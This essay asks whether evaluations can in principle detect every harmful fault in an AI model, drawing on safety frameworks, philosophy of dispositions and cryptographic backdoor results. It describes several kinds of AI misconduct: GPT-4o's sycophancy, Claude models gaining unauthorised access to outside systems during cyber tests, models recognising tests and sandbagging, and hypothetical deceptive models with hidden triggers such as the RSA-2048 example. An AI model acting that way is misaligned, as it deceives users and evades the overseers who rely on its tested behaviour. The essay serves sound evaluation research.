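# Whether every harmful property of an AI model can in principle be detected by evaluation

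## The assumption that testing can find every fault

AI developers learn what their models will do largely by trying them out. Before a release, the company and often outside testers run evaluations, which are procedures meant to find out whether a model has a given property by testing its behaviour or examining its internals. If they find something dangerous, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. Otherwise, the release normally goes ahead.

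This practice rests on the assumption that enough testing, or enough study of a model's internals, would reveal any dangerous fault in the model. Testing would be worth doing even on a much weaker assumption, such as that it catches most faults. But a developer who leaves out a precaution because of a clean result needs something close to the stronger assumption, at least where a single missed fault could do enormous damage.

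### Models, faults and tests

The models at issue are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Such a model consists of a fixed arithmetic procedure and a very long list of numbers called weights. Software converts the input text into numbers, which the computer combines with the weights in many steps. These steps produce intermediate numbers, called activations, and finally a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply, or output, is complete.

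Developers set a model's weights through training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of this process. The company takes a base model that has had a first round of training and trains it further on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then it has the model write its own responses, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The developer chooses the examples and reward signals, but no line of code specifies the resulting behaviour, so someone has to examine the model to find out how it behaves.

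A fault here means a property of a model that would cause harm in some circumstances where the model could be used. Faults include abilities, such as being able to walk an amateur through making a weapon, and tendencies, such as telling people what they want to hear. A model can have a fault for years without harming anyone if those circumstances never come up.

Most evaluation is behavioural, according to the textbook chapter *Evaluation Techniques*, and needs only black-box access, which means being able to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The simplest method is to send a fixed set of questions and score the answers. A low score is hard to interpret, though, because the tester may have asked badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited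 5% of a common type of memory bug. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions that surround a model while it works, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Testers therefore put a lot of work into getting a model to perform as well as it can. In red-teaming, they drop the fixed list and act as attackers, searching for inputs that produce harmful behaviour.

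The alternative is to examine the model's internals, which requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's complete description, including every weight and internal activation. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict what it does, and many people hope it will eventually catch what behavioural tests miss. One of its simpler tools is the probe, which reads one piece of information from the activations. *Evaluation Techniques* describes probes that Roger and colleagues trained in 2023 on written examples of an AI attempting a takeover. The probes also flagged such attempts when they were worded differently or written in other languages.

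Any of these methods can miss a fault that the model has or raise a false alarm about one that it doesn't have. An evaluation can easily avoid one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A test that failed every model would miss no faults, but it would be useless. Developers face the same tradeoff with the filters they put around their models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its filters will continue to block some harmless requests, because it wanted a wider safety margin against cyber misuse. So the claim that testing can find every fault is interesting only if the testing also passes most sound models.

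### Where practice leans on the assumption

The large developers have published safety frameworks, documents that commit them to precautions when their models become dangerous enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that in most of them the developer describes a level of ability that would pose severe risk, then uses evaluations to check whether a model has reached it.

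Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and defines "critical capability levels" as the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Its "early warning evaluations" estimate how close a model is to these levels, and a lower alert threshold is meant to warn Google before the model reaches one. If the assessment indicates that the model has reached none of the levels, Google deems the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to such harm. This assumes that the evaluations would have found those capabilities if the model had them. Google leaves a safety buffer, tests models with the kinds of tools that users are likely to add, continues monitoring after release, and acknowledges that its assessments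 often involve some subjective judgment. But if a model had a critical capability and every evaluation missed it, the framework would give Google no reason to act until something went wrong in use.

When detection works, so does the scheme. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it therefore required stronger safeguards. (The framework itself may not last in this form: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way.)

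Barnett and Thiergart identify two assumptions behind arguments of this type, and they doubt both. The first is that a model which doesn't show an ability in evaluations probably can't use it to do harm. The second is that evaluators will see weaker precursors of a dangerous ability before it appears. In their view, behavioural tests can prove that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but can't establish an upper limit.

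Release decisions also rely on clean test results. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for replacing rare experts in developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards, and because of this judgment Anthropic released it with no more biological protection than its predecessor had. Anthropic says it holds the judgment "with some uncertainty".

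Tendencies are harder to test for than abilities, and the reasoning about them is more elaborate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", which roughly means bad aims that affect behaviour in all kinds of situations and that nobody has noticed. The argument relies partly on a clean audit, the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic also cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and the way it trained these particular models. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness, where a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, may be more common than it believes. This would make an audit unreliable. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Claude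 models released in November expressed suspicion of being under test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, but still assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

Companies have started to hedge against faults that testing misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including sealed-off training environments and constant monitoring, so that if one layer fails, the others may still prevent serious harm. This reduces the dependence on any one evaluation. But at each stage somebody still has to decide, partly from evaluations of the model, whether the layers together are strong enough for it.

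### A fault that the tests missed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, the model provided them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits this exchange to Bloomberg. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

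OpenAI has explained frankly how the update passed a full review. Results were generally good in the offline evaluations, which score a model on stored questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and other areas, and in the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested whether the model would help malicious users do harm. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and people inside the company had been discussing the risk for some time.

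The one warning came from some of the expert testers who talked to the model, who reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on its good numbers over that impression, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

As far as OpenAI could tell, the sycophancy came from several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, where users sometimes favor the more agreeable answer. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Unsurprisingly, the A/B test didn't catch the problem, because it measured user approval, which the model had become too good at winning.

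By Sunday 27 April, early usage had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The fault was undetected at launch, but it was not undetectable. Ordinary users noticed it within days using only a chat window, and a test for sycophancy is not hard to devise. OpenAI set about adding one to its launch process. A fault is undetected if nobody has found it yet, and undetectable only if a stated kind of evaluator, with stated access and resources, could not find it. Calling a fault undetectable is therefore a claim about every search of a certain kind, and repeated misses do little to establish it.

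In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by using an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a further set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, so the evidence had been in the company's records for months. Known cases of missed faults include only those that someone later found.

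### Dijkstra's remark

Programmers worried about this long before language models existed. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) asked how anyone could know that a piece of computer hardware works. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. Each took only tens of microseconds, but trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Someone who tests the circuit as a black box can therefore try only a negligible sample, which may miss entire classes of critical cases. The circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so all of them have to be right. Dijkstra concluded that one can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

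At a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, the American computer scientist Alan Perlis argued that a number of properly studied test cases would be enough to test a program fully, and that the difficulty was choosing the right ones. Edsger Dijkstra replied that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970) records both remarks. AI developers now assume something close to Perlis's view about their evaluations.

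Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally. As the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes, if a program has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them does show the absence of bugs. Time was the only obstacle to testing Dijkstra's own multiplier this way, which would have taken 10,000 years. Dijkstra did not need to settle whether such a long test counts as a way of finding a fault "in principle", but the question matters a good deal for the assumption about AI.

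A language model is in some respects harder to check than the multiplier. Everyone agrees on what the product of two numbers should be, so a wrong answer is easy to recognise. No such standard exists for a harmless conversation, and the testers who thought GPT-4o felt off had no agreed measure to set against the good scores. Dijkstra's remedy is also harder to apply. He wanted programmers to stop treating programs as black boxes and to build them with a structure that a person could follow and reason about. Training isn't designed to give weights such a structure, so researchers must try afterwards to recover whatever structure the weights have.

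The assumption that testing can find every fault raises several questions. How much time, access and knowledge of what to look for does "in principle" allow an evaluator? Is the idea of a fault that no evaluation could reveal coherent? How much should a long run of passed tests reassure anyone? Do results from computability theory or cryptography make some faults undetectable, even to someone who can read every weight? How well have auditors done at finding faults that someone else hid on purpose? If a fault might escape every audit, how seriously should the people who build and regulate these models take that possibility?

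## What "detectable in principle" can mean

Whether GPT-4o's sycophancy was "detectable" before the launch depends on who was looking, with what tools and for how long, so the word means very little without those details.

### A definition in six parts

A property is detectable in a class of models if there is a procedure that

- uses only the stated access to a model,
- stays within the stated computing resources,
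- finishes by the stated deadline, and
- flags each model in the class with probability at least 1 − a if it has the property, and at most b if it lacks it.

Defining "detectable" therefore requires specifying six things: the property, the class of models, the evaluator's access to the model, the computing resources, the error rates a and b, and the deadline, which normally has to come before the harm. The error rates are probabilities because evaluators choose many of their tests at random and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

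Suppose the property is sycophancy, defined as flattering people who ask for feedback, and each model in the class either never does this or does it in at least one in a hundred ordinary conversations. The evaluator has a chat window, enough computing for 500 conversations and a week before the launch, and accepts error rates of 1%. In this easy case, testing 500 randomly chosen conversations is enough if the evaluator can reliably recognize flattery, because a model that flatters in one conversation in a hundred has only about a 0.7% chance of completing all 500 without doing so.

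If the class also includes models that flatter in one conversation in a billion, and nothing else changes, the same 500 conversations will expose such a model less than once in a million attempts.

Whether a harmful property is detectable in principle can depend just as much on how the property is specified. Nobody knows how to write a procedure that tests for "harms users in some way". The wording matters even when the property is an ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that someone worried about misuse only has to consider what people could get a model to do, while someone worried about a model acting on its own has to consider everything it can do, including things no human tester has drawn out.

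More access can help evaluators. By inspecting the weights of the one-in-a-billion flatterer, they might find what triggers its flattery. Access between a chat window and full white-box access can also be useful. Barnett and Thiergart mention giving evaluators a version of the model without safety training, or letting them train the model further on dangerous tasks. Attackers usually can't do either unless they steal the weights.

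*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise result about how computing resources affect detection. It studies backdoors, which are deliberately planted faults that show only on inputs carrying a secret trigger, through a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a function that answers yes or no to each input. The attacker then receives a random trigger and produces an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on almost all other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to work out which. The defender has the function's complete description and random examples of its answers, and the attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance.

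A defender with unlimited computing can win almost every time, provided the alteration affects a small enough share of inputs. The defender learns from random examples what the function should output on the given input, repeats this with fresh examples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the function's actual output differs. This works because a rare alteration hardly ever affects the examples. But if the defender's running time can grow only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, then under certain cryptographic assumptions the defender loses for some broad classes of functions, including the class of all circuits of moderate size, even though the functions and the access to them are the same.

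The same game shows why the definition of "detectable" should include error rates. A defender who guesses is right half the time. How much better the best possible defender does depends on how rare the alteration is and how flexible the class of functions is, so a class can be defendable if the required confidence is 60% but not if it is 99%.

Whether a fault counts as detectable also depends on how early it must be detected. In this game the defender raises the alarm when the trigger arrives, which is early enough if something can still block the model's reply. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because earlier cryptographic work constructed backdoors that no computationally limited defender can detect by inspecting the model beforehand. For other faults, even a test before release may come too late. Barnett and Thiergart note that a powerful model with bad aims could do damage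 during training or while the company is using it internally.

### A test for every fault, or one procedure for all of them

The definition requires uniform detectability, meaning that one procedure works on every model in the class. In the words of Christiano and colleagues, "there exists a detection strategy such that, for all" choices the attacker might make, the defender does well. Reversing the order of "there exists" and "for all" gives a much weaker claim, fault-by-fault detectability, which requires only that for every faulty model there exists some test that reveals its fault.

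The weaker claim is trivially true of any fault that appears on some input. The test is to send that input and flag the model if the reply is harmful. This test takes little time or money, needs only a chat window and never flags a sound model, but it is useless to anyone who doesn't already know the fault.

Cryptographers have faced the same problem. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. There are more texts than fingerprints, so some texts must share one, and a hash function is secure only if attackers can't find two that do. But as Rogaway (2007) explains in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, there is always a short, fast program that finds such a pair, because some program has the pair written into it and prints it out. So "no efficient program finds a matching pair" is false of every hash function, including the good ones. Yet it may be that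 no one knows which program prints the pair. Rogaway argues that people care about whether humanity can find a pair, and that the existence of such a program has no bearing on that.

Arguments about AI testing can easily slide from the trivial claim that every harmful fault shows on some input to the substantive claim that evaluators who don't know the fault have a method likely to find it. The trivial claim is true because a fault that never shows on any input never hurts anyone. Evaluators can send the revealing input, but only in the sense that anyone can pick the winning lottery numbers. It doesn't follow that they are likely to find every harmful fault, or that a model is probably safe if they have tested hard and found nothing. Perlis was more careful, and granted that choosing the right test cases was the hard part.

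Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluations could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model if the evaluators were better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. A failed search by the evaluators would then be good evidence that attackers would fail too. This is a lower standard than finding every fault, because faults that no attacker could find don't matter for misuse. They think current evaluations fall well short of that standard.

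### Trying every input

A burglar can open any combination lock by trying every code, which takes about an hour with three dials. Evaluators could similarly test a model on every possible input if there were few enough of them.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 (10^5) tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, roughly a page and a half of English, has 10^5 options for each token, so there are (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 possible prompts of that length. Including all shorter prompts adds about 0.001%.

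This number is finite, but no physical process could test every prompt. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms and is less than 10^18 seconds old. If every atom had tested 10^20 prompts per second since the beginning, they would have covered fewer than 10^118 of the 10^5000 prompts. A model has more four-token prompts than Dijkstra's multiplier has cases, and even the multiplier has too many cases to test in full.

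Almost all of these prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever send, but excluding them would still leave too many to test. If only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each point, there would still be 10^1000 prompts. Excluding gibberish could also miss harmful behavior, since an attacker may send it on purpose.

With unlimited computing, however, trying every prompt of a given length would reveal any fault that shows on a prompt of that length. So even uniform detectability, which requires a single procedure for all faults, is true if "in principle" means ignoring limits on resources, and putting the quantifiers in the right order isn't enough to give the claim content. If prompts could be any length, there would be infinitely many, and undecidability (the existence of questions that no program can answer in every case) would also matter.

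### Four senses of "possible"

People who say that a fault is detectable in principle may mean any of at least four things, each stricter than the last.

The weakest is that detection is logically possible: some test would reveal the fault, whether or not anyone could ever come up with it.

In a stricter sense, a property is detectable if the evaluator has enough information for a perfect reasoner with unlimited time to determine whether the model has it. A thousand harmless transcripts aren't enough to determine whether a model has a secret trigger, because a model with the trigger and a model without it could both have produced them.

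A still stricter sense requires that detection take a feasible amount of computing time. An evaluator may have all the necessary information and still be unable to extract the answer in that time. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, a 2011 essay, illustrates this with the largest prime number known at the time, 2^43112609 − 1. The phrase "the next prime after it" picks out exactly one larger prime, but nobody would say that number is known. This sense of "possible" also requires a method that someone could actually write down. Otherwise Rogaway's program, which already contains the answer, would count, and this sense would be no stricter than logical possibility.

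The strictest sense is detection in practice, by existing evaluators with the tools, money and time they have. A method that is feasible in theory can still be unavailable to them because the machine needed to run it doesn't exist yet.

### The model that waits for a factorisation

A thought experiment from the alignment literature illustrates the difference between these senses. A model behaves perfectly unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, in which case it does something terrible. RSA-2048 is a number of about 617 digits, published as part of a challenge to find the two primes that multiply to give it. Multiplying two primes is easy for a computer, but recovering them from the product is so hard that much of the internet's security has relied on that difficulty. Business Standard's *Explained* reported in November 2026 that conventional computers have no known practical way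 of recovering the primes for a properly generated number of this size.

The example comes from Paul Christiano's essay *Worst-case guarantees* (2019), where it is a deliberately silly objection to adversarial training, one of Christiano's favoured methods. In this method, a second model searches for inputs on which the first behaves unacceptably, and training then penalises the first model for that behaviour. Christiano's point was that the searcher could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to produce an input that triggers the bad behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) cites the essay and lists the factorisation among the signs by which a deceptive model might tell that its training was over, along with having run for longer and having more memories. The factorisation suits such a model because it is very hard to compute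 during training but likely to appear at some point afterwards.

The model's fault is detectable in the logical sense because a short prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048 would expose it. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 is not prime, so these factors exist.

It is also detectable given the available information if the evaluator has the weights, because the weights contain the rule and the digits of RSA-2048 determine its factors. If the evaluator has only a chat window, the answer depends on which replies count as available. The replies to all 10^5000 prompts would be enough to detect the property, but any replies testers could gather without the factors would look exactly like those of a harmless model.

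Whether a fault can be detected in feasible computing time can depend on whether the evaluator has black-box or white-box access. To trigger this fault through the chat window, a tester must type in the factors of RSA-2048, so triggering it is at least as hard as factoring the number. An evaluator who can read the weights doesn't need the factors. If the rule is legible, reading "misbehave on seeing two numbers whose product is RSA-2048" is enough to conclude that the model has the fault, because the evaluator knows that such numbers exist.

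Christiano's remedy uses this difference. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post that develops the idea, explains that the searcher no longer has to produce an input that makes the model misbehave. It only has to describe one, for example as "an input that contains a factorisation of RSA-2048". The searcher may not use descriptions such as "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone", since no model could be safe against them. The overseer then has to judge how the model would behave in a situation that nobody can create. An overseer with white-box access might get round this by altering the activations so that the model registers a factorisation, then watching what it does. This all assumes that someone can find the rule and read it, but cryptographic methods can scramble a program so that its workings are very hard to recover.

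In practice, no one could expect to catch this model through a chat window before release. Someone with the weights would have to find one rule among perhaps billions of numbers, with no hint that it was there. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hope to systematically track the structure that training adds to a model and use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, without needing a sample in which the behaviour occurs. This is still a research goal.

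Which problems nobody can solve also changes over time. *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* (Jacobs, 2025) reported an estimate by Craig Gidney of Google that a quantum computer with fewer than a million imperfect qubits, its basic units, could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in under a week. Earlier estimates had put the requirement at about 20 million qubits, and the machines of the time had at most a few thousand. The computation was therefore feasible in theory, but nobody had a computer that could run it. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had helped to find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't say which algorithms were affected. Rumours that an AI laboratory had cracked RSA-2048 were already circulating in November, though according to Business Standard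 no laboratory had publicly demonstrated it.

If someone publishes the factors, evaluators can run the test that reveals the fault, but anyone else can also trigger it. A laboratory that had the factors privately could test first. The deadline in the definition matters here because a fault that becomes detectable only when it becomes dangerous can't be detected in time to inform a release decision.

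*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* generalises the factoring example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about, so little should rest on factoring in particular. It also considers conditions that nobody knows can be met. A model might misbehave only on a text whose hash, under some standard hash function, is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but if it doesn't, the model is harmless. Without a proof that it exists, even someone who understood the model completely couldn't be sure that the model had a fault.

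### Recognising a fault and ruling one out

Even if an evaluator somehow had the model's replies to all 10^5000 prompts, someone would still have to pick out the harmful ones. People can have the evidence of a fault without recognising it as harmful, as happened for months with the January incident in Anthropic's records. If a model plants a subtle security hole in a program, a tester who reads the code and misses the hole has not detected it in any useful sense.

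Harmful properties get harder to recognize as models learn things their evaluators don't know. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that no human has thought of. They see a similar limit on one remedy for sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its actual ability on a test. Evaluators can try to bring out a hidden ability by training the model on examples of it, but there may be no examples of an ability that no human has.

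Certifying that a model lacks a fault differs from finding one, because a single harmful reply proves that a fault is present, while absence is a claim about every input the model might receive. A procedure that met the six-part definition could support that claim, up to its error rate. If it flags 99% of the faulty models in a class and passes this one, the pass is good evidence that this model is sound. A test for a single known trigger can't support the claim, since the model may have a different trigger. Honeypots, situations in which a model could apparently do harm unobserved, can't support it either. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that misbehaves in a honeypot has shown bad aims, but one that behaves well may just have recognised the test.

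Even a good procedure can certify that a model lacks a harmful property only if the model belongs to the class the procedure was designed for. The evaluator who held 500 conversations could rule out flattery only by assuming that any model that flatters does so at least once in a hundred conversations, and the evaluator can't confirm that assumption from the conversations themselves.

One way around this is to restrict the inputs a model can receive. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes that even if a program accepts infinitely many inputs, testing can still guarantee its behaviour on the inputs tested, such as every date within 10,000 years of today. A computer can test those roughly 7.3 million dates quickly. A company could likewise limit customers to a menu of 10,000 fixed requests, store one model reply to each and have people check them all. The stored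 replies would then be as safe as the checkers' judgment, but customers could no longer ask their own questions.

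## Whether an undetectable fault is a coherent idea

There is a short argument that no fault could go undetected by every evaluator. A fault is something that can cause harm, and harm is observable because somebody gets hurt or loses something. So every fault is observable, and the idea of an undetectable fault is confused.

### From harm to detection

By definition, a fault can cause harm, but it may never do so. For example, a model that misbehaves only when it receives the factors of RSA-2048 causes no harm if its owner retires it before anyone enters them. So even if all harm is observable, it follows only that someone could observe a fault after it had caused harm.

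Detecting GPT-4o's sycophancy only after release was tolerable because OpenAI could quickly restore the old version. Late detection would not be enough for a fault that first appears in a catastrophe.

The argument may not guarantee even late detection. Suppose a popular chatbot plays down symptoms slightly, so that the share of seriously ill users who put off seeing a doctor rises from 10% to 10.1%. Among ten million such users, 10,000 more people delay treatment. None of them can tell that the chatbot caused their delay, because a million others would have delayed anyway. A randomised trial would need about 1.4 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would also struggle to find people for the comparison group once nearly everyone used the chatbot.

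Other harms appear late, or nobody traces them to the model. If a coding model leaves a security hole in a program and a thief uses it five years later, everyone can see the theft, but investigators may blame the programmer who accepted the code. The evidence can also disappear. In *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, Fan (2026) describes the general case of a past event that left no recoverable trace. People can understand a claim about such an event, but no finite agent could gather enough evidence to settle it. If a company deletes a model along with its logs, many claims about the model may become impossible to settle for the same reason.

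Perhaps all harm is observable to an ideal observer who has a complete record of the world and can rerun history without the model. But then the argument holds only in the weakest sense of "detectable", which doesn't help evaluators.

### Faults as dispositions

A fault can exist without ever showing itself, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Philosophers call a property like fragility a disposition, meaning a tendency to do something under certain conditions, and most faults in AI models are dispositions too.

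The obvious way to define a disposition is the simple conditional analysis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets it out, an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it if those conditions arose. If this were right, creating the conditions would always show whether the object has the disposition.

C. B. Martin found a counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined attaching a device, the "electro-fink", that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire. In one version the wire is dead, and the device makes it live just in time to conduct. In the reverse version the wire is live, and the device makes it dead. In both versions, anyone who tests the wire by touching it with a conductor gets the wrong answer about its earlier condition,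 because the test causes the device to change that condition.

Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a different kind of interference, which Johnston called a mask and Bird an antidote. A glass packed in protective material doesn't break when someone strikes it. The glass is as fragile as before, but the packing stops the blow from having its usual effect. Bird (2004) concludes from finks and antidotes that the simple conditional analysis is false.

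AI systems can have both reverse finks and masks. Suppose a company's servers switch to a safer set of weights whenever a conversation looks like a safety test. This is a reverse fink, and testers never examine the weights that customers use. A filter that blocks harmful replies is a mask. Testing Anthropic's Fable 5.1 through its safeguards may reveal little about what the model would do for someone who stole the weights. Evaluation awareness can also make a fault disappear during a test, although the weights stay the same and the model is responding to a different input.

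A test can also indicate a property that the object lacks. In an example from David Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks whenever it is struck, but it isn't fragile. Likewise, an AI evaluation could produce a harmful result because the software around the model, rather than the model itself, supplied the dangerous step.

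Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen dispute these verdicts and defend the simple analysis. They say the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without packing*, which is a different disposition. Lewis instead ties a disposition to an intrinsic property of the object, one that doesn't depend on its surroundings. On his account, the live wire counts as live because it would conduct if it kept its present inner structure for long enough. The disagreement matters little to an evaluator, who can test for either disposition by stating the conditions in full. Both sides agree about what the glass would do with and without the packing.

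The dispute matters more when the interference comes from inside the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training alters the same weights that hold the dangerous knowledge. One could say that the model is disposed to help build weapons and that its refusal training masks the disposition. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue against describing people who follow rules this way. They say that an agent can't have a straightforward disposition that is masked by its own contrary dispositions if some of those are intrinsic and fairly permanent. If the same applies to models, a model that reliably refuses has no disposition to help, although other philosophers think intrinsic masks are possible. But if anyone can download the weights and remove the refusals with a few hours of further training, the model would cause harm in circumstances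 in which people could use it, so it is faulty on either view.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have proposed another definition, under which an object has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This accounts for some glasses being more fragile than others, but it handles rare faults badly. A model with one trigger among 10^5000 prompts would hardly count as disposed to misbehave, even if an attacker knew the trigger phrase and planned to use it. It is better to name the condition and say that the model is disposed to misbehave when it receives that phrase.

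A disposition usually has a causal basis, the underlying property that produces the behaviour when the conditions arise. For a glass it is the molecular structure, and for a language model it is the weights, of which the developer has a complete copy. A model's hidden fault is therefore very different from Fan's lost event, because all the evidence is there as long as the file exists, though someone looking for the fault may be unable to work out what the weights imply.

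### Whether an untestable difference is a difference

Verificationists hold that a statement is meaningful only if somebody could verify it. In their view, the claim that two models differ in a way no test could ever detect is meaningless. This view has a practical attraction for AI safety because it rules out an objection that no evidence could answer, that a model may still have a fault beyond the reach of all tests.

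According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudolf Carnap introduced the word "soluble" with a rule: if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule leaves open whether a sugar cube that stays dry is soluble. Carnap accepted this, but many philosophers found it deeply problematic. An equivalent rule for AI wouldn't settle whether a model is faulty until its trigger arrived, which is too late for anyone deciding whether to release it.

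A verificationist can avoid this by asking only that a test be possible. Whether the RSA-2048 fault meets that requirement depends on what "possible" means. If it means that some test exists, the fault meets it. If it means that people can run the test now, the model would become faulty on the day somebody published the factors, even though its weights hadn't changed. It seems much more natural to say that the fault was there all along and that publication only gave people the means to trigger it.

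A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* makes a similar point about a metal rod in a car. If the rod meets a safety standard, the car would be exactly as safe in a world where nobody had written that standard, but the commenter thinks it would be quite foolish to use the rod there. So one can agree with verificationists that untested safety is a poor basis for action and still think that the rod is in fact either sound or unsound.

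The verificationist's case is also weaker when two models have only done equally well on the tests so far. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, notes that different internal organisations can produce the same output. Zare concludes that evaluators can't infer a model's alignment from acceptable outputs alone, and need evidence that its dispositions stay stable when conditions and incentives change. The difference between two such models is an ordinary one that will show if those changes occur.

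Verificationists are right about one extreme case. If two models give every possible reply with the same probability to every possible input, and affect the world only through their replies, then neither can do harm that the other couldn't. A difference in weights that never affects an output is not a fault. For models that affect the world only through their replies, the idea of a fault that no possible input would reveal is therefore incoherent, but it is still coherent to suppose that a model has a fault no evaluator could find in time.

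### If every truth can be known, every truth is known

Verificationism has a more surprising difficulty. If all truths are verifiable, then all truths are knowable, which seems to imply that every truth is already known. The logician Frederic Fitch published the proof in 1963. It came from a 1945 report by an anonymous referee, whom researchers identified in 2005 as Alonzo Church. *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) gives the proof in full.

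K(p) means "someone at some time knows that p". The proof needs only some basic logic of possibility and the assumptions that whoever knows "A and B" knows A and knows B, and that people can know only what is true.

1. Suppose every truth is knowable: for every p, if p is true, then K(p) is possible.
2. Suppose also that some truth is never known. Perhaps an oak had an even number of leaves at noon on 1 May 1900, and nobody ever finds out. Call this truth q.
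3. Then the statement "q, and nobody ever knows that q" is true. Call it u.
4. By step 1, it is possible for someone to know u.
5. But anyone who knew u would know its first half, q. So someone would know q.
6. They would also know its second half, which would therefore be true. So nobody would ever know q.
7. Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so it is impossible for anyone to know u. This contradicts step 4.

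The suppositions in steps 1 and 2 can't both be true. Anyone who keeps step 1 has to give up step 2 and accept that every truth is known by someone at some time, including the number of leaves on every tree there has ever been. Most people would rather give up step 1. In 1976, W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn took the proof to refute verificationism. Timothy Williamson says it isn't a paradox, only an embarrassment to philosophers who had overlooked a simple counterexample.

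No published work seems to apply this proof to the claim that evaluators can detect every fault in an AI model. The proof looks easy to adapt at first, because detection behaves like knowledge in the relevant ways: one can detect only what is there, and anyone who detects two things together detects each of them. So if every *truth about a model* were detectable, each of those truths would be detected by someone at some time. The statement "This model has fault F, and nobody ever detects F" can be true, but no evaluator can correctly report it.

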